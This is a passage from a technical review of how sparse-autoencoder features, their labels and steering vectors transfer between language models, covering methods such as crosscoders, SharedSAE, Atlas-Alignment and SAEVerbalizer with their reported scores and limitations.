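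A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for further training. On the Pythia pair, an SAE that started from the transferred weights reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less compute than one that started from random weights. That figure includes the compute for training the maps, which was about 1 per cent of a full SAE run, but not the compute for training the smaller model's SAE. If the same percentages held for full runs, someone who had to train both SAEs would save roughly 18 to 30 per cent of the total compute. For small dictionaries, training the maps can take more compute than the transfer saves.

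During further training, directions initialized from the transferred SAE rotated less than those initialized from random vectors, so the old labels are more likely to still apply. Latents that never activate in the original SAE tend to stay inactive in the new one.

Some kinds of latent transfer more consistently than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. They called a latent structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. They then multiplied each latent's activation by its direct effect on the score of the next token, and correlated these products before and after transfer. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either well or badly.

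Steering vectors for languages showed a similar divide. A vector mapped from Gemma 2 2B made the 9B model answer in German 83 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the 9B model's own vector. For Greek, the figures were 4 and 87 per cent. Vectors for languages that were common in a sample of web text tended to transfer better, so a label about a rare topic may be riskier to carry over than a label about a comma in a list. All of these tests used pairs of models from one family with the same tokenizer.

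### One adapter pair per model

Stitching together each pair of five models in both directions takes 20 maps. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connect each model to a common space of 3,072 dimensions, so five models need only ten linear adapters, one into the space and one out of it for each model. Two small networks shared by all the models sit between the adapters and the common space. Kim and colleagues call this arrangement the Universal Activation Bus.

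Kim and colleagues trained the common space on matched text positions from Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. The loss is low when a model's own vector and the other models' vectors for the same text can be recovered from the common space. It also pulls the four representations of one text together and pushes those of different texts apart. To add OLMo 2 7B later, they froze everything else and trained only OLMo's two adapters, using the average position of the four source models as the target. 10,000 text positions worked as well as 100,000 for finding the matching text in another model.

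The team then trained a single SAE on vectors from the four source models in the common space. It has 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time. To test whether each latent kept its meaning across models, they compared the active latents of two models on the same text by Jaccard overlap, the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. The average overlap between source models ranged from 0.591 to 0.614, compared with about 0.001 for random sets. An overlap of 0.6 means that 24 of each model's 32 active latents are the same. Pairs with OLMo, whose activations were not used to train the SAE, scored 0.602 to 0.613.

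The shared SAE reconstructs activations less accurately than separate SAEs do. Replacing a model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40, while separate SAEs with the same settings and amount of data raised it by 0.06 to 0.13. Kim and colleagues report that the shared SAE retains 94 to 99 per cent of the separate SAEs' usefulness. On that scale, 0 per cent corresponds to replacing the activations with zeros, which raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7, so even a fivefold difference in added loss looks small.

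The common space also has a rank limit. OLMo's vectors have 4,096 entries, and mapping them to 3,072 dimensions and back recovered only 73 per cent of their normalised variance, compared with at least 98 per cent for the source models.

Kim and colleagues also measured these overlaps only on models they had selected for compatibility. Before training, they fitted a simple linear map between Llama 3.2 3B and each of nine candidates, then checked how often a mapped vector was closest to the right text among 4,096. The match was right at least 98.6 per cent of the time for four candidates and less than 5 per cent of the time for the other five, which included Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini. They left those five out, so they tested the method on only about half of the models they considered.

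### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary directly from several sets of activations, without a common space underneath. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design in a note that they describe as preliminary. The activations can come from several layers of one model or from several models. For two models that read the same token, the equations are

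f = ReLU(W_enc^A x_A + W_enc^B x_B + b_enc)

x̂_A = W_dec^A f + b_dec^A,  x̂_B = W_dec^B f + b_dec^B

Each latent has a single activation f_i and two decoder directions, d_i^A and d_i^B. Training minimises

‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

The last term charges for the length of each direction. If a latent helps to reconstruct only B, its direction for A should shrink towards zero. The relative length

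r_i = ‖d_i^B‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

is therefore near 0.5 for a shared latent, near 0 for one specific to A and near 1 for one specific to B. Researchers use it mainly for model diffing, which means finding what changed between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

A label for a shared latent's activation applies to both models automatically, because they share that activation. But the encoder adds contributions from both models, so someone who runs only model B lacks half of the input and gets different activations.

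### False model-specific latents

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the length penalty can shrink a decoder direction to zero even for a feature that both models have, so a zero-length direction does not prove that one model lacks the feature.

Shrinkage is one reason a latent can appear specific to the chat model when its concept is present in both models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and its latent has activation 1 whenever the concept is present. For a concept of strength s, the best decoder length r minimises the squared error plus a penalty on length, (s − r)² + λr. The solution is r = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the length is 0.8 for the chat model and exactly 0 for the base model, so the base model appears to lack the concept.

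The penalty can also leave one concept split between two latents. A shared latent incurs a penalty of f(‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖). Two separate latents with the same activation, one for each model, incur f‖d^A‖ + f‖d^B‖, which is the same total. Sharing a latent doesn't lower the loss, so a crosscoder may contain a "base-only" and a "chat-only" latent for the same concept.

To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues use a test they call Latent Scaling. They take a latent that seems specific to the chat model and find the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations. A multiple near zero supports the claim that the latent is specific to the chat model, while a large one shows that the base model also represents the concept. The test relies on the two models having compatible coordinates, which a chat model inherits from its base.

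To fix this, they replace the length penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of latents active per token across a batch. Without the penalty, nothing shrinks the directions, and two latents for one concept take up two active places instead of one. The resulting crosscoder had more truly chat-specific latents. Unlike in the original version, relative length also picked out latents that helped close the gap between the base and chat models' predictions. These included latents for refusals, false information and the tokens that mark turns in a chat.

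*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active often and on several unrelated things. So the latents that most need new labels may also be the hardest to label.

### Separate encoders for each model

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a method, developed for vision models, that gives each model its own encoder so that the models don't all have to be run together. For each training batch, the encoder of one randomly chosen model produces a code, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations from it. This aligns the latent numbering across models and trains each encoder to work alone.

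*SPARC* (2025) instead links models by making them use the same active latents. It adds up the encoder outputs of all models and keeps the K latents with the highest totals. Each model keeps its own activation strengths, which can differ for the same concept. The method can also link images with text, but it normally needs every model present to choose the latents.

### How SharedSAE works

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, combine a joint choice of latents with training for use on one model alone. They linked the base versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, reading each model at about 85 per cent of its depth. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 128 are active at a time. Training proceeds as follows:

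1. Run the four models on the same text and align their tokens into windows, as in the comparison of separately trained models. Take each model's vector x_m at the last token of the window.
2. Encode each vector with that model's own encoder: a_m = ReLU(W_enc^m (x_m − b_m) + b_lat^m).
3. Divide each a_m by its length and add up the results. The 128 latents with the highest totals form the active set I. This is the joint TopK, and Ognev and colleagues call the normalised activations votes.
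4. Half of the time, use the 128 strongest latents of one randomly chosen model as I instead.
5. Set every activation outside I to zero, and reconstruct each model's vector with its own decoder.
6. Rescale each model's activations and decode them with every other model's decoder as well. This is cross-reconstruction.

The loss is the average error of the models' own reconstructions plus the average error of the cross-reconstructions, with a small term to revive inactive latents.

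An example with two models and three latents shows why step 3 divides by length. Suppose the first model's activations are (3, 4, 0) and the second's are (0, 600, 800). The raw totals are (3, 604, 800), so selecting the one latent with the largest total would pick the third, which is active only in the second model. Dividing by the lengths, 5 and 1,000, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), which total (0.6, 1.4, 0.8). The largest total now belongs to the second latent, which is active in both models. In practice, the typical vector lengths of the four models differ by up to three orders of magnitude.

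The shared dictionary is a numbered list with no vectors of its own, and each model has its own encoder row and decoder direction for every number. SharedSAE therefore has as many parameters as four separate SAEs, and any saving in work comes from labelling the list once instead of once per model.

### Removing one component at a time

Ognev and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time to find out what each contributes. These tests used less data and more active latents than the main experiment, so their scores can be compared only with each other.

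| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| no normalisation of votes | Gemma's share of the vote rises from 25 to 93 per cent |
| no training with one model's choice | Gemma's explained variance, when used alone, falls from 0.727 to 0.155 |
| no cross-reconstruction | explained variance across models falls from 0.602 to 0.042; activation correlation falls from 0.874 to 0.698 |
| no rescaling between models | explained variance across models falls from 0.602 to −42 |
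| one learned scale per model instead of a new one for each token | explained variance across models falls from 0.602 to 0.545 |

A negative value means that the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average vector. Without normalised votes, the models' own reconstructions got only slightly worse, so training error alone would not have shown that one model was controlling the dictionary. Cross-reconstruction also had almost no effect on the models' own reconstructions. It is meant to give each latent comparable activations in every model, although the joint choice alone already produced a correlation of 0.698.

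The last row matters for interpreting the other cross-model scores because the rescaling normally uses the length of the target model's encoder output at each token, which is unknown unless the target model also runs. A fixed scale doesn't require running the target model but is less accurate.

### Reconstruction and agreement

The main comparison tests each model alone, with its own encoder choosing the active latents. Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations. It is 1 if the model predicts as well as before, and 0 if the reconstruction works no better than using the average vector as the replacement. For separate SAEs, the correlation is between each latent and the latent it correlates with most in another model's SAE.

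| Dictionary | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Median activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.428 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.785 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 | 0.000 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 | – |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6 per cent of the variance that separate SAEs explain, and the unexplained share rises by about a sixth, from 0.169 to 0.197. Its latents correlate across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separately trained SAEs, even though the matching rule favoured the separate SAEs by letting several latents share a partner. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds had a median correlation of 0.770 between matched latents. By this measure, SharedSAE latents with the same number in two different models correspond about as well as the best matches between two SAEs for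 one model, although the seed comparison covers only one pair.

The zeros make the other shared methods look worse than they are. When run on one model at a time, SPARC activates 7,719 latents for Gemma and 31,097 for OLMo. For pairs that include Gemma, only the heavily used latents count, and the median correlation is between 0.74 and 0.77. For the other pairs, the many rarely active latents pull the median to zero. The correlations for SPARC and the universal SAE also come from versions with less training than those in the first two columns. SharedSAE's main advantage over SPARC is that many more of its latents correlate across models.

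On an average token, 59 latents are among the 128 strongest in all four models. Those 59 explain 0.725 of the variance on average, compared with 0.803 for all 128. Much of what matters for reconstruction is therefore common to all four models, while the rest differs between them.

### Attaching a model to a frozen dictionary

A shared dictionary would save little labelling if it had to be retrained for every new model. Ognev and colleagues add a new model by training only that model's encoder, decoder and constants. The original models determine which latents are active for each token half of the time, and the new model's encoder does so the rest of the time. The original models' encoder and decoder weights stay fixed, as do the labels.

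They tested this four times, each time training the dictionary on three of the four models and attaching the remaining one. Used alone, the attached models reached 97 to 98 per cent of the explained variance of separate SAEs with the same short training, and about 95 per cent of that of the fully trained SAEs in the table above. The median activation correlation with the original models was 0.785, the same as for models trained together from the start. Each attachment took less than an hour on one GPU.

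The method also worked on models that were less like the originals. Qwen3.5 2B replaces ordinary attention in three of every four layers with a linear form that takes less compute. It reached 97 per cent of its reference SAE, but only 43 per cent without training on its own choices. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Tencent's Hunyuan 1.8B both slightly exceeded their reference SAEs.

Simpler ways of attaching a model did less well. For the held-out Gemma model, a linear map into one original model's space, in the style of Atlas-Alignment, gave a correlation of 0.722 but only 69 per cent of the reference SAE's explained variance. In the stitching results above, an SAE similarly encodes mapped activations reasonably well but reconstructs them poorly.

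### Does training force the agreement?

SharedSAE's training rewards the models for using the same latents at similar strengths, and the tests then measure that same agreement. High agreement could therefore result from the training and reveal little about the models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three measures of sharing, which latents the models use and how strongly. They address this with the single-model and frozen-dictionary tests.

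When each model's encoder selects its active latents independently, no information from the other models enters the measurement. SharedSAE's median correlation falls from 0.90 under joint selection to 0.785, and SPARC's falls from 0.94 to zero. Joint selection can therefore create a lot of apparent agreement, even allowing for SPARC's many rarely active latents. The encoders' weights still reflect joint selection in the single-model test, because training rewarded agreement. But the correlations were measured on text outside the training set, so the encoders must at least have learned something that generalises. On Wikipedia, which was not in the training data, SharedSAE's median was 0.72.

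The frozen dictionary is a stronger test because its latents cannot adjust to suit a model added later. But the new encoder still learns from which latents the original models activate, and a linear encoder can learn to detect any property that is easy to read from the activations, even if the model does not use it. The agreement therefore shows that the new model contains the information, which is enough for many labels about inputs, but not that it computes with the same features.

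A variant without a new encoder avoids this problem. Ognev and colleagues trained only a decoder, which reconstructs the new model's vectors from the original models' latent activations. This reached 80 per cent of the reference SAE's explained variance for Gemma and 88 per cent for Qwen3.5, so much of the variation in the new model can be predicted from the others' latents. Some of this reflects general similarity between models, since an ordinary linear map between two models' raw vectors explained 61 per cent of the variance on average. A control with random weights would help here too.

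The decoder directions give weaker support. On the two geometry measures used earlier, SharedSAE's directions scored 0.34 (SVCCA) and 0.31 (RSA), compared with 0.17 and 0.00 for shuffled pairs. Latents with the same number thus have related positions in different models, but the geometry is far from identical.

Training for agreement could also hide real differences between models. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents seemed specific to one model, but only 305 still did in a sample of 100,000. After further checks on the least shared latents, Ognev and colleagues found 24 that responded in only one model. As with crosscoders, most apparent differences came from the method of measurement. But a dictionary trained to favour latents that serve all four models will tend to leave out features that only one model has, so 24 is a poor estimate of how many such features exist.

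### Where the evidence stops

The four original models and the attached ones all have between one and two billion parameters, except Qwen3.5, which is slightly larger. The training text is English web text selected for educational value, so results may differ for rare topics, code and other languages. The main results come from one depth. In an earlier, smaller experiment at about half depth, the shared dictionary explained 92 to 96 per cent as much variance as separate SAEs when each model ran alone, which is encouraging but covers only one other depth.

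Three shared dictionaries trained from different seeds had explained variance within 0.003 of each other for each model. They may not contain the same latents, though, so a retrained shared dictionary could still need matching to the old one. A shared dictionary also gives its latents new numbers, so the existing labels for Gemma Scope or Qwen-Scope don't fit it. Somebody has to match or rewrite those labels once before later models can benefit. Stitching keeps the old numbers, but it has only been tested within one model family at a time.

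## Tests of reusing labels on a new model

The simplest way to reuse labels is to keep the whole SAE. A fine-tuned model inherits its base model's activation coordinates, so the old SAE still runs on it with the same latent numbering. Whether the labels still hold depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the activations. Models with no common origin first need matched features, a map between their activations or a shared dictionary, and errors in any of these can also make a label wrong.

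### Keeping the SAE after fine-tuning

An informal experiment from 2024 tested SAEs on copies of their original models that had been trained further. An SAE for the first version of Gemma 2B failed on a copy that had gone through chat training and then further training on Python code. An SAE for Mistral 7B mostly worked on a copy with further training on mathematics.

| Measure | Gemma 2B copy | Mistral 7B copy |
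|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between old and new activation vectors | 0.66 | close to 1 |
| Variance explained by the old SAE | −10.27 | 0.58 |
| Added next-token loss with the SAE's reconstruction | 4.21 | 0.16 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activations before and after fine-tuning | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The same SAE explained 97 per cent of the variance on the original Gemma, but its reconstructions on the fine-tuned copy were far less accurate than using the average vector for every input. The chat version of this Gemma model has weights unusually far from the base model's, so the failure may not be typical.

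The last row is the most relevant to labels. The experimenters ran the same text through each model before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the activations of about a thousand latents. In Mistral, most latents stayed active on the same tokens, so most of their labels should still hold. In Gemma, the SAE as a whole no longer worked, but about 10 per cent of the sampled latents had correlations above 0.8, so a few labels may have survived. However, the experimenters did not score any labels, and they used the kind of text the SAEs were trained on. Code and mathematics would have been a harder test, because the fine-tuned models probably differ most from the originals on them.

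They also compared each latent's direct effect on next-token scores before and after fine-tuning. The correlations were 0.95 for Gemma and above 0.99 for Mistral, but this is weak evidence. They used the same SAE before and after fine-tuning, so each latent's decoder direction stayed the same and only the model's final output matrix could change the result.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on MedGemma 4B, a version of Gemma with medical training. The SAEs explained about 99.7 per cent of the variance on 100 medical prompts and on 100 general ones. They conclude that the SAEs remain valid for the fine-tuned model, which is reasonable for reconstruction, but they did not test the SAEs' existing labels.

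### Why good reconstruction does not prove that labels hold

An SAE reconstructs each activation vector without using the text that produced it. Suppose fine-tuning swapped the vectors for French text with those for Korean text. The SAE would receive the same collection of vectors, so the explained variance would not change, but the latent labelled "text in French" would now be active on Korean text.

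Real fine-tuning doesn't make changes this drastic, but it could plausibly make smaller ones of the same kind. If a model fine-tuned for medicine starts using its direction for chemical names to represent drug brands too, the old SAE can still reconstruct the new vectors perfectly, but the label "chemical names" becomes too narrow.

A high score can also hide poor reconstruction of most latents' contributions. If a single direction carries 99 per cent of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly and explains only 70 per cent of the rest still scores

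0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.997

It is unclear whether this explains the MedGemma result. But 0.997 is much higher than the average of 0.83 for separate SAEs in the SharedSAE comparison, and Sadanandan and Behzadan compared 0.997 with a fixed threshold of 0.95 instead of the SAEs' score on the original Gemma.

A sensible description can also fail, as one did for latent 3818 at layer 17 of MedGemma. Sadanandan and Behzadan varied the wording of questions about one chest X-ray to find out what the latent responds to. Its average activation was 344.5 on four questions that asked whether a finding was present, and 0 on four that asked whether it could be ruled out. They concluded that the latent distinguishes these two kinds of question.

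Their other examples do not fit this description. The latent was inactive on "Is there pleural effusion?" but had an activation of 268 on "Is pleural fluid present?", although both questions are about presence. It was also inactive on "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" but active on "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?". The description was new, but a transferred label could fail in the same way, and a few well-chosen questions might not reveal the failure.

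### Copying a label through a match

If the new model has its own SAE, the next option is to match the two dictionaries and copy each label to the matched latent. Most of the matching studies described earlier compared two labels that a language model had written separately. A more direct test would measure how well the copied label predicts the new latent's activations.

An experiment by Ognev and colleagues comes close to this. They sorted text positions into ten content categories and, for each category, picked the five latents in each model's separate SAE that identified it best. They then replaced each latent with its best-correlated counterpart in another model's SAE and measured the counterpart's average precision for the same category. Average precision is high when the positions with the strongest activations belong to the category.

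The counterparts kept 97 per cent of the original latents' average precision overall, and between 78 and 104 per cent in individual categories. If we treat each category as a very broad label, the labels applied almost as well to the counterparts as to the originals. But they were weak labels even for the original latents, which had an average precision of only 0.15 to 0.43. The test also used the most selective latents, which may be easier to match than most.

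Narrow labels are likely to do worse. The median correlation between matched latents in these SAEs was only 0.43. To see what this means for a label, suppose that two latents are each either on or off, and that both are on for a small share p of tokens. If the new latent is on for a fraction o of the old latent's tokens, their Pearson correlation is

r = (o − p) / (1 − p)

which is almost equal to o when p is small. At a correlation of 0.43, a label that described the old latent perfectly would therefore describe only about 43 per cent of the new latent's activations. Real activations vary in strength, so this is a rough guide.

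Such a label could still get an ordinary detection score. Suppose half of the test passages activate the new latent and the other half are random passages that do not. The label would correctly predict 43 per cent of the first half and nearly all of the second, for an accuracy of about 72 per cent. Ordinary SAE labels scored about the same on their original latents in the tests described near the start. A test of copied labels should report the two halves separately, because the average does not show how many activations the label misses.

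### Aligning a new model to a labelled dictionary

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the work of training and matching an SAE for every new model. They start from one labelled dictionary, which they call a Concept Atlas, and learn how its latents relate to the individual neurons or residual-stream entries of a new model, which needs no SAE of its own. Their atlas is a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

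Both models read the same passages. For every passage, the method records the highest activation of each unit in the new model and of each latent in the atlas. This gives two matrices, A_s for the new model and A_c for the atlas, with one row per passage. Taking the highest value avoids the problem of aligning tokens, but it also discards where in the passage a concept appeared. The method then scales the rows to length 1 and finds the matrix T that minimises

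‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖², subject to T Tᵀ = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Row k of T describes unit k of the new model as a combination of atlas latents. The constraint makes the rows perpendicular and gives each one length 1, so no two units can have the same description. Ordinary linear regression lacks this constraint and can give large weights of opposite sign to latents that are often active together.

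To search for a concept, the user makes a query vector q with a 1 for each relevant atlas latent and a 0 for every other latent. The score of unit k is the cosine between q and row k of T. Suppose a unit's row is 0.8 for "chess", 0.6 for "board games" and 0 for everything else. A query for chess alone scores 0.8, and a query for both scores (0.8 + 0.6)/√2 = 0.99. The full list of scores is also a direction in the new model's activation space. The user can add this direction to the model's activations to steer its output.

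Puri and colleagues fitted the map on 500,000 passages and tested it on another 500,000. They compared Procrustes with four other methods, including regression and plain correlation.

| Test | Procrustes | Best other method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages by concept (average precision, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, layer 19) | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.046 |
| Finding the right neuron (mean reciprocal rank, same layer) | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.015 |
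| Steering several layers of the same model | 85 | 48 | 1.6 |

The first test is the closest to copying a single label. For each of 100 random atlas latents, the team translated the latent into a direction in the new model and ranked passages by their similarity to it. Average precision ranged from 0.36 to 0.49 across GPT-2, three Qwen models, Ministral and Llama Instruct. This is about eight to eleven times the random level, so the map carries information about meaning. But it is still far from 1, so many of the highly ranked passages do not activate the original latent.

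The results of the second test look much better, partly because the test is easier. Puri and colleagues took 454 neurons whose existing descriptions had passed a reliability check and generated text to fit each description. They used the atlas's average activations on that text as the query. Reciprocal rank is 1 if the right neuron comes first and 1/2 if it comes second. Guessing among 454 candidates would give an average of about 0.015, which matches the random score they report. The search therefore seems to have covered only the 454 checked neurons, not the thousands of others in the layer. A query built from many atlas latents is also more informative than the single latent used in the first test.

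The steering score is the increase in concept-related text at the best steering strength, as a share of the largest possible increase. If 10 per cent of outputs concern a topic without steering and 55 per cent do with it, the score is (55 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 50 per cent. Steering one layer at a time gave scores of 27 to 55 per cent in Llama and about 24 per cent in GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 3B. These results come from only ten queries, and the score does not penalise incoherent text. Still, Procrustes did much better than random directions everywhere, which suggests that atlas labels can be used to find useful directions in models with no SAE of their own.

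The map gives every atlas concept a direction in the new model, even if the model lacks that concept. The atlas also omits anything that its own SAE missed. Puri and colleagues estimate that alignment costs ten to a hundred times less than the usual way of interpreting a new model, but part of that saving comes from skipping the search for new features.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) presents a related method that starts from a library of features learned from a panel of several models. As Ognev and colleagues describe it, the method attaches a new model by fitting only a linear decoder from the library to the new model's activations. The panel still determines when each feature is active, so the labels remain correct for the panel by construction. The decoder shows how strongly the new model's activations follow those features.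 The decoder-only variant of SharedSAE described earlier is a version of this method. Ognev and colleagues point out that neither atlas method checks how far the models share the labelled features.

### Transferring the labeller

Instead of copying labels, researchers can train a model to write them and use it on other dictionaries. In *SAEVerbalizer*, the labeller is a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model. A short fixed prompt asks for an explanation, and the method adds the latent's decoder direction v to the activation vectors h of part of the prompt at one layer:

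h′ = h + α n v / ‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the vectors before the addition, and α, usually 0.2, sets the strength. Fine-tuning changes only the later layers and trains them to produce the latent's Neuronpedia label. The largest labeller was trained on 48,000 pairs of directions and labels.

To label latents from a smaller Gemma model, the team first converted the latents' decoder directions with a linear map, much as in model stitching. They fitted the map to the two models' activations on the same tokens.

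Each score below is the percentage of new labels that a language model judged to agree with Neuronpedia's. The test sets contain only latents whose Neuronpedia labels passed a quality filter, and the last two columns use a stricter filter. The SAE's nested training favours low-numbered latents.

| Latents and labeller | Standard filter | Strict filter, low-numbered | Strict filter, all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
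| Gemma 3 27B, the training dictionary (262,000 latents) | 52.3 | 80.5 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B, an unseen dictionary (65,000 latents) | 64.4 | 56.5 | 65.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, through a map to the 27B labeller | 32.8 | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, with its own labeller | 37.6 | 56.0 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, through a map to the 27B labeller | 18.2 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, with its own labeller | 17.6 | 35.5 | 14.7 |

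The labeller clearly transfers to another dictionary for the same layer of the same model. Two of the three scores are higher than on the training dictionary, although the test latents differ, and latents in a smaller dictionary may be easier to describe. Scores are lower when the labeller is transferred to another model. For the 1B model, fewer than one in five labels outside the low-numbered set agreed with the reference. But a labeller trained specially for that model did no better, so the map is probably not the main cause of the low agreement.

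Agreement with a reference label can understate or overstate the quality of a new label. One latent had the reference "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the new label "forever". Its strongest activations were consistently on the word "forever", so the new label seems more precise. However, the test sets excluded latents with unreliable references, and these latents may be the hardest to label.

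A labeller given only a latent's direction has a more basic limitation when its labels describe the inputs that activate the latent. In the worked example earlier, latents A1 and B2 had the same decoder direction, but A1 was active on all cities and B2 only on cities outside France. *SAEVerbalizer* would receive the same input for both, so it could not distinguish them. Its labels therefore need the same checks against activations as copied labels.

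### Label scores in a shared dictionary

The most detailed evidence on transferred labels comes from SharedSAE, whose latents have the same number in four different models. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 latents, of which 20 were active on at least 1 per cent of tokens, 60 on between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and 20 on less than 0.1 per cent. They generated labels from a million text positions and scored them on another 200,000 using FADE, a framework with four measures:

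- Clarity is high when the label is specific and unambiguous.
- Responsiveness is high when the latent's activations correspond to the concept in the label.
- Purity is high when the label picks out this latent's activations and not unrelated ones.
- Faithfulness is high when changing the latent changes the model's behaviour in the way the label describes.

The researchers produced labels in two ways. In the first, they wrote a single label from the passages with the strongest combined activation across the four models. In the second, they wrote a label from each model's own passages and kept the clearest of the four. In the transfer test, they scored a label more widely only if it reached a clarity of 0.9 in at least one model.

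| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness | Share passing the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shared label, only in models where it passed | 0.979 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.281 | 10.6% |
| Single shared label, transferred | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 17.2% |
| Clearest of four labels, transferred | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.422 | 0.205 | 30.0% |
| Separate SAEs, only where their labels passed | 0.954–0.975 | 0.558–0.625 | 0.373–0.451 | 0.320–0.414 | 4.1–10.2% |

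The transferred averages appear to include the source model, where the label had already passed. One sentence in the paper refers to "all target streams", but the table and the appendix describe scoring on all streams, meaning all four models. Including the source model raises the average. If its clarity score is between 0.9 and 1 and the four-model average is 0.850, the other three models must average between 0.80 and 0.83. For the clearest of four labels, the same calculation gives 0.86 to 0.89. Clarity therefore falls somewhat more than the table suggests, but the fall is not drastic.

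The transferred labels score about as well on responsiveness and purity as the labels that passed the filter in separate SAEs. This is good evidence that a clear label for a shared latent can describe its inputs in several models. Faithfulness is lower, at 0.207 compared with 0.320 to 0.414. Ognev and colleagues found no significant difference in faithfulness between shared labels, in the models where they passed, and the separate SAEs' labels. However, so few labels passed that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

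Most of the shared dictionary's labels were not reliable enough to be worth copying. If the 17.2 per cent refers to the sampled latents, the averages are based on only about 17 of them. The low pass rate is mainly due to weak automatic labelling, not the shared dictionary, since the separate SAEs had even lower pass rates. Their rates are best compared with the 10.6 per cent in the first row, because the 17.2 per cent counts labels that passed in any of four models.

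Ognev and colleagues then removed the filter and correlated the scores of the same latents across models. For the shared labels, the correlations were 0.93 for clarity, 0.92 for responsiveness and purity, and 0.37 for faithfulness. A label that describes inputs well in one model is likely to do so in another, but its faithfulness in one model is a weak predictor of its faithfulness in another. Vague labels such as "word-initial uppercase fragment" probably contribute to the high correlations, because they can score badly in every model.

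In a separate test, a language model labelled each of 90 latents once per model, using that model's own passages and without seeing the labels from the other models. For 88 of the 90, all four labels named the same concept. Most of the latents concerned phrases or grammar, and 15 concerned abstract topics or patterns of discourse. Ognev and colleagues chose the latents partly for their high correlations across models, so we should expect less agreement in a random sample. In another example from the paper, the labels for one latent mention marijuana or drugs in three models and "food or drug-related terms" in the fourth.

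All these scores come from the four models used to train the dictionary. For models attached later, the evidence on meaning covers six latents, including one for the conditional "would" and one for hedging words such as "perhaps". In the three attached models that Ognev and colleagues checked, these latents had activation correlations of 0.64 to 0.99 with the original models. The six came from a search that kept only concepts that worked in all four original models, so they show that labels can carry over to an attached model, but not how often they do.

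### Labels that hold for inputs but not for effects

The faithfulness scores are low because a label about inputs depends only on when a latent is active, while the latent's effect also depends on its decoder direction and on the later layers. Latents in two models can have identical activations but different effects, because their decoder directions and the models' later layers can differ.

For example, suppose a base model and its chat version both have a latent for insults. In the base model, the latent might make further insults more likely, while chat training might have changed the later layers so that the latent leads to an apology instead. The label "insults" would be correct in both models, but reducing the latent to make the chat model more polite could make it less polite.

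Ognev and colleagues looked for such differences by scoring each latent separately on its role in detecting inputs and its role in producing outputs. Across pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.52 for the input scores and 0.48 for the output scores. One model's scores therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other's (the square of the correlation).

They also added the decoder directions of 280 latents to each model's activations and listed the 30 tokens each direction promoted most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 19 per cent, compared with 0 for mismatched latents. The true similarity is probably higher, because the comparison counted only identical strings. For example, a latent for the study of rock layers promoted words like "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

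Steering gave more encouraging results for some kinds of latent. The team steered 12 labelled latents in all four models, and language models judged the outputs without being told which latent had been steered. When the steering strength equalled the latent's own strong activations, the share of outputs expressing the labelled concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, and the text stayed about as coherent as before. At twice that strength, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but coherence fell noticeably. Steering random latents at the same strength changed the share by at most 4 points.

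Whether steering worked depended on what the label described. Latents for rock layers and for text in capitals worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names, large quantities and years in citations never worked at any strength, although their labels accurately described their inputs. A latent that detects a month name does not necessarily make the model write one. Input labels are therefore a reasonable starting point for steering another model only when they describe a broad topic rather than a specific kind of token.

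### When copying saves money

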